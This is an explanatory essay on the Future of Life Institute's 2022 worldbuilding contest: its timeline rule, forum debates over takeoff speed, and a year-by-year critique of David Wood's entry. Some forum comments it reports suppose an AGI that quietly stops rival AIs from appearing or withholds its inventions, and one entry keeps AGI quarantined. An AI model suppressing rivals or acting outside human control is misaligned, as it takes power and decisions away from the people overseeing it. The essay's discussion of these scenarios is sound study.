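# Year-by-year timelines in AI worldbuilding contests

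## What did the 2022 contest ask for, and why did it want every year filled?

Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world with enough detail and consistency that stories could take place in it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, gives the example of Star Wars. Its films share a world where faster-than-light travel is easy and AI has never got past human-level robots, and a viewer would be surprised to meet something out of Star Trek there. In 2022 Aguirre and a colleague, Anna Yelizarova, ran a contest in which entrants had to invent a hopeful version of our own world in 2045.

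The invented world had to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use that term loosely, so in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast episode about the rules, Yelizarova defined it as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. Entrants also had to write the history that led to their 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year from 2022 onward. This history was an unusual requirement, because most people who imagine a future don't describe how it came about.

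### How the contest ran

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and closed it on 15 April. Its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited writers, economists, scientists, AI researchers, students, film-makers, experts in geopolitics and science-fiction enthusiasts. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research organisation that entered its own team, reported that the contest drew about 500 registrations but only 144 groups finished. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page attributes those 144 entries to 352 people from 44 countries.

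FLI's staff read every entry and passed the best ones to a panel of judges, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*. The judges picked 20 finalists in May, and FLI published those entries in full on the contest's website. For the next month anyone could send in comments, which the judges were to use in ranking the finalists. Some finalists promoted their own entries. The Millennium Project's notice, *2045 World Build Contest* (2022), guided readers through the team's entry page, section by section, to the feedback link. Jackson Wagner, another finalist, wrote a guide to his favorite entries, *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and included his own. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June but named them on 30 June. The feedback form was still open when Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, published the list of winners.

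The prizes were modest for the work involved: one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000, ten of $1,000 and up to five more of $2,000 at the judges' discretion, for a total of up to $70,000. To encourage group work, FLI raised the prize with the size of the team. A team of five won double, so each member got two fifths of what a solo winner would have. If every winner had been a team of five, the total would have been $140,000, which probably explains why *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum article, reported prizes of up to $140,000 while FLI's own announcements gave a figure of roughly $100,000.

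### What every entrant had to accept

Entrants could not invent just any 2045. The Future of Life Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, set out seven ground rules, facts about 2045 that every entry had to take as given:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for five years or more.
3. Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector of the world after another.
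4. The US, the EU and China keep up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
6. The world has had its troubles, but no major war or other global catastrophe.
7. The world is no dystopia, and its prospects look good.

Within those limits, an entry had to be plausible and aspirational. FLI added that worldbuilding is not prediction, so entrants didn't have to pick the most likely course of events. Yelizarova said FLI chose 2045 because it is close enough for most people alive today to see, whereas a writer who sets a story much later can reimagine almost everything.

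The ground rules describe the 2045 world that an entry portrays in some detail, but say much less about the years leading up to it. Only two rules significantly constrain those years, by requiring that AGI arrive by 2040 and that no major war or global catastrophe happen along the way. Entrants could decide everything else about how the world got to 2045.

Aguirre explained that he and Yelizarova had kept the geopolitics close to today's so that AGI would be the one big change. He admitted to "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and such a recognisable world, and saw resolving it as part of the entrants' job. Three weeks after the contest opened, FLI added a note to the launch post saying that the ground rules should push people to work out exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives. Several readers doubted that any believable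 story could satisfy all seven rules.

### Four parts and a question sheet

An entry had four parts that had to fit together: a timeline; two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045; written answers to FLI's questions; and an original piece of art, music or video, no longer than five minutes if it was a recording. A story might, for example, show somebody using an institution that the answers had explained. The launch post gives no weights for the four parts, so it is unclear how much a strong timeline could make up for a weak story, or the reverse.

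The question sheet matters for the timelines because FLI used it to ask for causes outright. FLI asked how each world had kept AGI safe and under control, how it had avoided an arms race, and whether it had one dominant AI system, several, or many. It also asked who held national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how advanced AI had affected that. Other questions covered the distribution of wealth, a big problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, a new technology other than AI, changes in how countries govern emerging technologies, and a sector of the economy that AI had transformed. There were also questions about the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, human rights in the US and a second country, and how people find fulfilment.

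The launch post lists 14 questions, but the Millennium Project counted 13. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) also lists 13. It contains the timeline and answers that David Wood, a futurist who entered the contest, posted on his blog, dw2. In his numbered copy of the sheet that entrants filled in, question 12 asks about human rights in both the US and a second country. The launch post splits this into two questions, but the content is otherwise the same.

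The merger did leave entrants less room, since each answer had to stay under 250 words and one answer now had to cover two countries. The launch post had allowed 500 words for the question on national decision-making, an exception that neither Wood's account nor FLI's later competition page mentions. Even without it, an entrant could write more than 3,000 words of explanation on the question sheet alone.

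### The timeline rule

For each year from 2022 to 2045, FLI required at least two events and one data point. An event is a dated occurrence in the invented history, and Yelizarova's examples were an international agreement and the creation of an institution. A data point is a single statistic for the year, such as a change in GDP or life expectancy. A complete timeline covers 24 years, so it has at least 48 events and 24 data points.

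FLI did accept incomplete timelines. The judges would consider an entry that covered fewer than 23 years, but "at a disadvantage", and FLI would disqualify one that covered fewer than 10. Taken literally, these rules let an entrant leave one year blank without penalty. A team could also have remained eligible with 20 events, 10 data points and 14 blank years.

The 2028 entry in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) is an example of how the form was filled in. The first event is a fusion reactor, which AI helped to design, running for more than an hour and producing far more energy than it takes in. The second is a destructive cyber battle over Taiwan, after which the world's nations commit more seriously to avoiding another. The data point is that 41% of the world's people have a mental illness or are unhappy with the state of their mental health.

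That year fully satisfies the rule, though its three items are unrelated. FLI set the number of items per year but didn't require an event in 2028 to follow from one in 2027, or the statistic to bear on the events beside it. The examples in FLI's launch post also lack context. The sample event, "X invented", leaves out the inventor, and the sample data point, "GDP rises by 25%", leaves out the reason.

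### Why FLI wanted a path

FLI gave four goals for the contest as a whole: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to collect ideas for its own policy work and projects, to meet collaborators outside its usual circle, and to improve how it talks to the public about risk. Worldbuilding was already one of the methods of its Futures program, along with storytelling, scenario planning and forecasting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023).

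The timeline mostly serves the policy goal. In the launch post, the Future of Life Institute described the entries as "relatively detailed roadmaps" from the present day to a desirable 2045, and hoped that some would point to policies it could investigate and then perhaps advocate. A worldbuilding meeting it held in 2019 had already fed into its policy work. Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that if entrants suggest new institutions or new ways of tackling problems, "those can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". A policy team can't do much with a description of a wise global regulator in 2045 unless it also knows what somebody did in 2024 to get one started.

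This is a good argument for a path, but it doesn't explain why the path needed something in every year. The organisers' only explanation was a remark by Yelizarova in the podcast. She said that filling in more than 20 years with three items each would help with the richness of the world and with "thinking through how we've achieved certain things". These are separate benefits. Any past makes a world feel richer, even a string of unconnected inventions, but unconnected inventions don't help with the much harder task of thinking through how people achieved something.

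Aguirre favored worldbuilding because he thought that people who start from the present and look forward tend to make small adjustments to what they already know, while people who have to jump straight to 2045 feel free to imagine something radically different. He also thought that concrete detail raises questions that abstract discussion misses. A writer who puts a character into a self-driving car soon has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on its passenger. Dated events might raise similar questions about history, such as who signed a treaty and why in that year, although Aguirre didn't extend the point to the timeline himself. He did say that a goal helps people see "what would have to happen between now and then", even if the world never reaches it. Entrants therefore imagined 2045 first and then worked out the events leading to it.

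Both the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the entrants described the task as explaining how a future world came about. In its trailer for a later podcast series on eight winning entries, FLI listed good news from 2045, including an averted climate disaster and the absence of major wars, then summed up what it had asked entrants to imagine in one word, "How?" A team from two Cambridge research centres that won a second prize said in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that its task was to produce a timeline of how its world "came to be". In the summary of his entry, Wagner asked how to get from today's fractious politics to a civilisation able to handle powerful AI.

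### Two ways to fill 24 years

The rule and the stated purpose don't quite match, then, and the question is which of them the timelines follow. An entrant can fill the years with transition reasoning: an account of who brings about each change, why they can, and what resistance they overcome. An entrant can also fill them with a milestone list, a series of dated achievements with no account of what causes them. Two events from Wood's dw2 timeline, slightly shortened, are milestones in this sense:

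- 2035: A novel written entirely by an AI tops the New York Times bestseller list.
- 2036: A film created entirely by an AI wins Oscars.

Nobody in particular does anything here, and either line could move five years in either direction without disturbing the other. Wood does better with American politics. His timeline has more US states adopting ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, in 2025, and a president from neither of the two main parties in 2033. His answer on the question sheet supplies the link, which is that voters could now support a new party without fearing that they had wasted their vote. He doesn't say who got the states to change their voting systems, or how they got past two parties with every reason to object. With those people added (the additions are invented here, for illustration), his two events become transition reasoning:

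- 2025: Legislators from both main parties block ranked-choice voting in several US states, so campaigners take it to a referendum and win.
- 2033: Voters who can now back a newcomer without wasting a vote put a third-party president in office.

By the letter of the timeline rule, FLI would have accepted either pair.

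## Do the contest's rules leave room for a believable path?

Soon after the contest opened, some readers argued in the comments under the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* that no believable history could end in the 2045 described in the ground rules. An entrant could therefore explain every change in a timeline and still fail to convince them.

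One reader objected to the combination of two rules: by 2045 AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is still transforming the world one sector at a time. The reader expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, within a couple of years of AGI. With it would come a technological singularity, a burst of progress so fast that nobody can say much about what comes after it. On this view the most drastic change in history would be over by about 2042, and a 2045 in which the US, the EU and China still balance one another would make no sense. The reader concluded that a story could not be both plausible and within the rules, as FLI had asked.

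A commenter called Czynski went further, expecting an AGI that could improve itself to transform everything within months, and probably within weeks. Czynski thought the rules left room only for "no takeoff at all", and advised entrants to break them and write a plausible world instead. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### The organisers' reply

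One of the people responsible for the rules answered that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting, "but not too interesting". They had changed little besides AI in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and FLI planned to try more radical assumptions in later contests.

Changing one thing at a time lets an experimenter isolate a cause, and it suits a contest about AGI. But the method is awkward here because the critics' point was that AGI would change the other things too.

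The organiser also cited Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, which then gave a probability of about 20% to a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. This partly defends the rule, since FLI had said that entries need not be predictions, and a one-in-five chance is plausible enough for a story. But it also means that, on the organiser's own evidence, the five years that every entrant had to accept were unlikely. Another commenter distrusted the figure, arguing that people who expect a singularity have little reason to collect points on a website. The organiser replied that Metaculus users don't have to tie up any assets and that the best forecasters there know the arguments well. The commenter accepted the correction but pointed out that a site less than ten years old can't have much of a record on questions that take decades to settle.

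Aguirre left entrants to resolve this tension. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he told them to work out how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions that had required. An entrant could satisfy the timeline rule by writing "AGI invented" beside 2040 and moving on to fusion power, but under the ground rules something must be holding AGI back after 2040, and readers will want to know what it is.

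### The arithmetic of a slow takeoff

A commenter named Rohin tried to show that the five years could pass without anyone holding AGI back. He relied on a definition of slow takeoff, evidently from Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", in which the world economy completes a doubling over eight years before it first doubles in two. His argument went like this:

1. An economy that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year, because 1.09 multiplied by itself eight times is roughly 2.
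2. Suppose that growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and that "AGI" means the AI that exists at that moment. Four years of the doubling remain.
3. The two-year doubling comes next, which brings the total to six years.
4. A half-year doubling follows that, and the singularity comes later still.

So more than six years separate AGI from the singularity, and the rules need only five. Rohin didn't attach dates, but if AGI arrives at the start of 2040 and each doubling follows directly on the last, they come out as follows:

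| Time the economy takes to double | Average growth per year | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 2036 to the end of 2043 |
| 2 years | 41% | 2044 and 2045 |
| 6 months | 300% | first half of 2046 |

The arithmetic works, but it gives entrants an odd setting for their stories. In 2045 the economy is growing by 41% a year, and the character whose ordinary day the entrant describes has perhaps a year before ordinary life ends. Rohin more or less accepted this, since he had first suggested writing about a society two years before the singularity. The definition also allows slower growth in 2045, because it doesn't require the two-year doubling to come straight after the eight-year one. With a four-year doubling in between, growth that year would be about 19%.

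The bigger weakness is in step 2. Rohin said that people use "AGI" loosely and chose a convenient meaning, the AI of a world with 9% growth. He called that roughly double the current rate, though it is triple a current rate of about 3%. Growth of 9% is still modest for AGI as the contest defined it, which could do AI research, run factories and design better factories. Aguirre said on the podcast that productivity would be "skyrocketing". An entrant who wants Rohin's six years probably has to settle for a weaker AGI than the one FLI described.

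### What forecasters now expect

The rule that AGI arrives by 2040 looks easier to accept than it did in 2022. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but it dates from 2023 and may be outdated.

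The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence is still in dispute. In *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come less than a year after AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. Full automation of coding should come no later than AGI, since an AI that matches humans at every task can also write code. A five-year gap between AGI and superintelligence is therefore only part of the remaining 40%.

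In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (GovAI, 2026) asked a narrower question, whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers, and reached a less one-sided result. In his model, this requires two things at once. AI has to take over research tasks fast enough that the people doing the remaining tasks don't become the bottleneck. Each chip also has to do more research than before, or a fixed stock of chips gets spread ever more thinly over the automated tasks. Progress accelerates only if the return on each of these is above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles what it yields. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, though the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations.

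That is close to even odds, and the model leaves out some things that could slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power for training and experiments. It also doesn't estimate how many years anything takes. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with Czynski's certainty. A five-year gap between AGI and superintelligence looks like a minority forecast, as it did on Metaculus in 2022, but it isn't contradictory.

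### Would the balance of power survive?

Czynski replied to Rohin that even a takeoff that slow would cause moderate to major geopolitical disruption and transform nearly every sector at once, an objection that no calculation about years can answer. Czynski also thought an eight-year doubling was implausible once AI was improving itself, but said the disruption would come either way.

China's economy grew at roughly 9% a year for about three decades after its reforms began in the late 1970s, which is a large part of why the ground rules list it as one of three great powers. But China rose without a war between the great powers, and "steady, if uneasy" is a fair description of much of that period. So 9% growth is probably compatible with the rules.

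The next stage is harder. If three powers start out equal and one enters its two-year doubling while the other two are still growing at 9%, the leader's economy will be 30% larger than either rival's after one year and nearly 70% larger after two. An entrant who keeps the balance steady has to explain why the acceleration reaches all three at about the same time, or why the leader shares it. Reporting a treaty isn't enough, because the leader has the least reason to sign.

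### Stories in which somebody holds AGI back

The other way to satisfy the rules is to let AGI be as powerful as the critics feared and have someone restrain it. kokotajlod suggested a version of this in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's post. In that version, the AGI has already worked out all the advanced technology there is, but people have asked it to release its inventions slowly to avoid shocking them. It also leaves many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people like those governments to matter.

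Kokotajlod meant this partly as a test of how far entrants could bend the rules. Jackson Wagner, who had not yet entered, replied that it was exactly the work FLI wanted. He suggested that AGI might turn out to be hard to scale and get stuck near human level, though he thought it very unlikely to stop at such a convenient point. He also suggested that a story could end in 2045, while everything still looked nice, in a world heading for catastrophe by 2050. He thought this quite likely, but expected the judges to mark it down as less than aspirational. An organiser agreed with most of what Wagner had written.

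Czynski wasn't persuaded by the slow-release story, arguing that if the first developer holds its AGI back, a second or third will soon build one and use it without restraint. Another commenter answered that a true AGI could quietly stop its rivals from appearing. Perhaps it could, but then whoever controls that AGI controls the world, and the balance of power that the rules require between the US, the EU and China exists in name only.

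Kokotajlod's more serious worry was about luck. How good the future is depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI share human goals, and Kokotajlod expected entrants asked for a happy ending to set all of these to "easy mode". Kokotajlod compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would imagine a less infectious virus, better masks and more obedient publics, and a government that planned from those stories might impose lockdowns that caused harm but were too weak to work. Kokotajlod's remedy was to keep the background realistic and let people's actions produce the good outcome, however difficult those actions were.

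This criticism is more serious than the charge of contradiction, because FLI hoped to take policies from the entries and a lucky takeoff speed can't be made into a policy. An organiser agreed that the interesting stories were those in which things go well "due to agency rather than luck" and said that FLI would consider adjusting the rules to say so. FLI later added a note to the launch post, possibly as a result.

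### What the entrants thought of their own scenarios

Wagner described the task as telling the most realistic story possible under "unrealistic constraints", which he considered worthwhile so long as the story wasn't absurdly improbable. He thought it was fine to write about a good outcome with a 30% chance, but that a story with a 0.001% chance might mislead people. He compared the contest's 2045 to the business plan of an ambitious rocket company, which reads like overly specific science fiction until somebody carries it out.

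After he became a finalist, Wagner admitted in the comments that his own entry also made some things too easy. It has governments adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of policies, and other new institutions as if this were "effortless and inevitable", without reasoning about how the transition would happen. He actually thought it was a long shot that would take a lot of hard work by many people. He hoped the story would inspire that work, which he felt made up for some of the unrealism.

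Wagner had also read the other finalists and was surprised by how gloomy many were about corporations and the climate, though few were gloomy about controlling AI. He thought many entrants didn't realise how difficult that was, which would mean they had unknowingly treated the most important problem as easy.

Michael Vassar, who led the team behind the third-prize winner Hall of Mirrors, had more extreme doubts. He discussed the entry on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast. The team met the AGI rule with a single AGI, quarantined so tightly that it barely affects anything, while weaker AI transforms the economy. Wagner's guide to the finalists quotes the team's summary, in which AGI stays "at a distance" from the world. Vassar thought that letting it any closer would end the world almost immediately.

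Vassar called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that AGI would come much more slowly, and that humanity would survive for that reason. Czynski made nearly the opposite complaint on the forum, that the years after AGI were too slow to be believable. Vassar also put the chance that his imagined society would fall apart well before 2045 at more than 70%, and perhaps more than 80%. He said he had tried to avoid assumptions with less than about a 10% chance of coming true. That is hard to reconcile with a fraction of a percent, unless he excluded the careful handling of AGI, which the contest had more or less forced on him.

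Mako Yass, who won first prize, entered because people were saying that the contest's specifications were impossible to meet. In his episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, he recalled thinking that they "had a really good point" but that their argument had holes, and that an entry that got through one was bound to surprise people. A comment under the launch post that appears to be his says that five years of AGI without a singularity created some tension, but that the solution had been clean and easy to find.

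Yass also shares many of the critics' beliefs. He thinks AI will probably go from self-driving cars to something far beyond human ability in about four years, with no long period of roughly human-level robots, and he faults science fiction for assuming otherwise. He therefore couldn't base his entry, To Light, on a slow takeoff. It depends instead on researchers discovering a dangerous system's intentions before anyone releases it, and on that discovery frightening governments into working together.

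## What does one complete timeline look like?

In David Wood's timeline, too, frightened governments bring the world safely to 2045. He submitted it on 11 April 2022 and posted it on dw2 on 15 May. It has an entry for every year, beginning with the 2022 mid-term elections, which leave American politics deadlocked, and ending with AGI decoding messages from an alien civilisation that plans to reveal itself to us.

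Wood wrote that the timeline fits the framework of a video he made for the same entry. *Mind phones, healthy 135-year olds, superintelligent AI that sets us lessons*, a blog post that reprinted the timeline, says the video describes three waves of turbulence, transformation and transcendence. The events fit this pattern. Riots, an engineered virus and small wars fill the years to 2028. New treaties, nanotechnology and longer lives follow until the mid-2030s. Later events are mostly marvels, such as phones that transmit thoughts, family holidays on the Moon and a proof that time travel is possible. The last action by a government or an alliance is in 2034.

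### Eight statistics that come back

Wood gave eight statistics for two or more years, and these account for 20 of his 24 data points. The other four cover world literacy, opposition to AGI, the share of energy from fusion, and time spent in a metaverse. The repeated statistics show how fast his world has to change. The table spreads each change evenly over the years between two values.

| Statistic | Values in the timeline | Implied change per year |
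|---|---|---|
| World population in "full democracies" | 6.4% (2023), 9.2% (2027), 35.7% (2032), 100% (2041) | +0.7 points, then +5.3, then +7.1 |
| Net greenhouse gas emissions, in billions of tons | 59 (2026), 47 (2030), −10 (2034) | −3, then −14 |
| Working-age Americans with no job and not looking for one | 38% (2024), 58% (2033), 96% (2040) | +2.2 points, then +5.4 |
| World population on powerful anti-ageing drugs | 23% (2031), 99.2% (2039) | +9.5 points |
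| Habitable land used to rear animals for food | 38% (2025), 4% (2035) | −3.4 points |
| World population with a mental illness or unhappy with their mental health | 41% (2028), 0.4% (2042) | −2.9 points |
| World population signed up for cryonics | 0.001% (2029), 24% (2036) | multiplies by 4.2 |
| Violent deaths worldwide | 590,000 (2022), 59 (2045) | −33% |

The three statistics with more than two values all change faster over time. Wood starts from figures close to those of the early 2020s, changes them slowly for a few years, and puts most of the change in the 2030s. The figure of 59 violent deaths seems to come from simple division, since it is exactly one ten-thousandth of 590,000.

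The decline of work is perhaps the largest social change in Wood's 2045, and the timeline's events barely explain it. South Korea tries out a universal basic income in 2024, the first of many such schemes, and no later event mentions jobs, pay or benefits. Yet by 2040 only 4% of working-age Americans have a job or want one. Wood's starting figure of 38% outside the labour force is close to the share for all Americans over 16, so Wood was probably counting pensioners. Even so, about 15 million Americans would have to give up paid work every year after 2033.

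The timeline leaves out the explanation, which is in his answers to the question sheet, also on dw2. AI learns to do every part of people's jobs, including the parts that need creativity and compassion, and by the late 2030s most people live on a "universal citizens' dividend" from automated production. In his answer on wealth, inequality grows during the 2020s because profits go to the owners of capital and of a few AI platforms. It shrinks in the 2030s because of "better politics", as governments close tax loopholes together and voters back redistribution.

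### Sixteen democracies become ninety

Most of the politics involves one invented institution. In 2023 the G7, the club of seven rich democracies, becomes the D16, whose sixteen members promise to champion free elections, independent courts and media, and distributed power. By 2030 it is the D40 and includes Russia. It replaces GDP with an Index of Human Flourishing and revises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover what Wood calls transhuman issues, such as people's freedom to alter their own bodies. In 2032 its members set up a surveillance system to detect weapons of mass destruction and similar dangers. In 2034, now the D90, it enforces the Singularity Principles so that nobody creates a dangerous AGI by accident.

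The Singularity Principles, a set of recommendations for steering powerful technologies, come from Wood's own book, *Vital Foresight* (2021). In his answers, they are enforced by the D16, an alliance he designed to grow and to act where a veto would stop the United Nations. Anyone inside or outside the alliance who tries to get around the principles faces economic sanctions severe enough to shut their project down. He doesn't explain how sanctions would shut down a project in China, which by his account stayed wary of multi-party politics until the mid-2030s.

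The alliance adds 24 members in its first seven years and 50 in the next four. Wood took his data points from the ratings of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm that covers 167 countries and territories. Its index for 2025 lists 26 full democracies and 48 flawed ones, 74 in all (EIU, 2026). By that count, the D90 would need at least 16 countries that are not democracies now to reach 90 members. That isn't absurd, since four countries moved up into the flawed group in 2025 alone.

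The share of people in full democracies is much harder to reach. EIU puts it at 6.6% for 2025. EIU has recently rated India, the US, Indonesia and Brazil as flawed democracies. If all four qualified as full democracies by 2032, the share would be about 35%, still slightly short of Wood's figure. That would leave nine years to turn the rest of the world into full democracies, including the 39% of people who live under what EIU calls authoritarian regimes.

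Wood's answers do give a reason for China's move to competitive elections. Its leaders had feared the apparent chaos of politicians who depend on fickle voters, and that fear faded once AI was fact-checking online debates in real time. This explanation is thin because it assumes that disorderly debate was the main thing keeping China's rulers from holding such elections. But it identifies an obstacle and something that removes it, which no event in the timeline does for China.

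### Longer lives

The medical thread is the most continuous. In 2027 one D16 country approves metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, as a treatment for ageing. In 2029 a trial extends the remaining lives of middle-aged dogs by 25%, and the public starts asking for the same. In 2031, 23% of the world's people, about two billion, regularly take powerful anti-ageing drugs. By 2038 rejuvenation therapies are in use around the world, and in 2039 women past menopause are having children again.

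Each step makes the next one more believable, which is rare in this timeline, but the pace is less convincing. Regulators usually take many years to move from a successful animal trial to a widely used human drug, and Wood allows two. His 99.2% figure for 2039 is also a share of the whole population, so it has to include nearly every toddler.

In his answers, normal metabolism causes damage in and between cells, and the body's mechanisms for repairing it wear out. Medicine learns either to restore these mechanisms or to replace whole organs with better artificial ones. Opponents he calls "naturality advocates" resist until the results win people over. They appear in the timeline only once, at a birthday party in 2032, where a few of them chant that 120 years are enough for anyone.

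The guest of honour at that party, in 2032, is the first person to reach 125. Wood has someone reach 130 in 2038 and 135 in 2043. The 125-year-old would have been born in 1907, and the person reaching 130 and 135 in 1908. People born in those years were still alive when Wood submitted his entry, but the last with a well-documented age, Inah Canabarro Lucas of Brazil, died in April 2025. The oldest known person after her was born in August 1909 and could not turn 125 before 2034. So all three birthdays are already impossible, however fast medicine advances.

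The timeline also includes cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. The number of people signed up for it more than quadruples every year from 2029, from roughly 85,000 to about two billion in 2036. Scientists don't revive a frozen mammal until 2042, or a human until 2045, so a quarter of the world signs up at least six years before there is evidence that the process works on a mammal. Anti-ageing treatment is in use everywhere only two years after the total reaches two billion.

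### From 59 billion tons to less than nothing

Wood's climate thread starts in 2025, when floods and storms kill tens of thousands of people in North America and Europe. Governments rush through a large trial of geo-engineering to reflect sunlight away from the Earth, and argue over it before agreeing to act together. Net emissions reach a record 59 billion tons of CO2 equivalent in 2026 and then fall to 47 billion by 2030, or about 5.5% a year. CO2 equivalent counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect.

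That first stage is close to what the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) now asks for. Warming will pass 1.5°C, and in October 2026 UNEP worked out the fastest route back to that level by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the route requires cutting emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Emissions would fall from 58.4 billion tons in 2025 to about 48 billion in 2030, one billion more than in Wood's timeline, and 32 billion in 2035. UNEP's summary, reprinted on a blog as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives an average cut of 5.7% a year. Governments' new climate pledges would lower emissions by only 5% to 8% by 2030, even if every country met its pledge.

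After 2030, Wood's timeline departs from UNEP's route. Annual net emissions fall from 47 billion tons to minus 10 billion in four years, an average drop of about 14 billion tons each year. That is almost as much as China emits annually. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) puts China's share at 29.5% of a world total of 55 billion tons, or about 16 billion.

Wood gives two causes. The first is AI, which improves climate models, speeds up fusion, finds scalable ways to remove carbon, helps make cultivated meat cheap enough to replace farming, and works out which marketing messages change opponents' minds. The second is nanotechnology, in the form of tiny factories that place atoms precisely and can clean the air. In the timeline, these factories mature in 2034, but emissions would pass zero during 2033 if they fell evenly from 2030. Wood's answer on nanotechnology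 helps a little by dating its commercial start to the early 2030s, but industry would still have to build most of the equipment in about three years.

UNEP is much less confident about carbon removal. Its route requires removing about 320 billion tons of CO2 from the air over the rest of the century, which it calls uncertain because the technology may not scale up and societies may not support it. Removing that much would take 32 years at Wood's 2034 rate, but someone in his timeline declares victory over runaway climate change in 2035.

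### Eight crises before 2029, and none after

A near-disaster that moves governments to act can be called a warning event. Of the 14 events that Wood put in 2022 to 2028, eight are crises or upheavals, and each has its good consequence written into the same entry:

| Year | What goes wrong | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-term elections leave US government deadlocked | Many people want more constructive politics |
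| 2022 | A large stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value, collapses | Society sees the dangers of flawed financial systems |
| 2023 | AI-driven fake news sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people | Interest grows in the Singularity Principles |
| 2024 | Terrorists release an engineered virus, and Iran and Israel fight a cyber war | Countries commit to preventing a repeat |
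| 2025 | Storms and floods kill tens of thousands, and geo-engineering divides the world | Governments resolve to act together on climate |
| 2026 | Mass opposition brings down Russia's president | Russia and its neighbours turn to democracy |
| 2027 | North and South Korea fire missiles at each other | North Korea's regime changes and the two countries reconcile |
| 2028 | States fight a destructive cyber battle over Taiwan | Nations commit more firmly against cyber battles |

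In six of the eight entries, the crisis leads to a mood, a resolution or a promise. Power changes hands only in Russia and Korea. The other event in each year from 2023 to 2028 is an advance: the D16, the Korean basic income, a US cabinet post for the future together with voting reform, the AI song, the new drugs, and the fusion reactor. The crises stop after 2028, and the worst thing in the 34 events from 2029 onward is the chanting at the birthday party.

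The most realistic part of the table is the one promise that fails. After the cyber war of 2024, countries commit to preventing another, but a second one breaks out in 2028. Their second commitment holds for the remaining 17 years of the timeline.

Wood explains in his answers why the later commitment holds. He says the conflicts of 2024, 2026, 2027 and 2028 together produced a "never again" mood, in which a new generation of leaders agreed to put certain weapons beyond use. Independent AI systems, each built for a narrow task, then watch for anyone developing weapons of mass destruction, in a system modelled on existing chemical weapons inspections. Citizens distrust the surveillance at first, but they accept it after demonstrations that the software, which uses cryptographic methods borrowed from blockchains, can't give an advantage to anyone with access to the data.

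This is much better than the timeline, where the monitoring system appears in 2032 without explanation. It gives the new promise a means of enforcement that the old one lacked, and explains how the public came to accept it. But it leaves out who negotiated the agreement and what the great powers got in return for letting outsiders inspect their weapons programmes, so it is hard to count as full transition reasoning.

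### AGI arrives without an arrival

The ground rules required AGI by 2040, but Wood's timeline doesn't include its creation. An AI writes a hit song in 2026, discovers new mathematics in 2031 and passes the Turing test in 2033. In 2034 the D90 acts to prevent a dangerous AGI, which implies that none exists yet. An AI writes a bestselling novel in 2035. In 2036 the last prominent sceptic, an Ivy League philosophy professor, accepts that AGI exists, and the pope gives his blessing.

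Someone presumably built AGI in 2034 or 2035, or earlier without anyone agreeing that it counted. Wood's answers suggest that there was no single moment to record. In them, several companies' systems coexist, each bound by a rule against seizing another AI's resources. The systems begin trading services, the boundaries between them blur, and by the 2040s people just say "AGI" instead of "the Alphabet AGI" or "the Tencent AGI".

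That doesn't quite fit the dates, though it is a reasonable way to imagine it, since people do argue about whether an AI is general long after it has become useful. In the timeline, AGI is already a single system in 2037, when it explains convincingly that it is not sentient, and in 2038, when it improves itself. In Wood's answers, developers build the rule about resources into every advanced AI from the late 2020s, at least five years before the D90 begins to enforce the Singularity Principles. He doesn't say who persuaded all the developers to do this.

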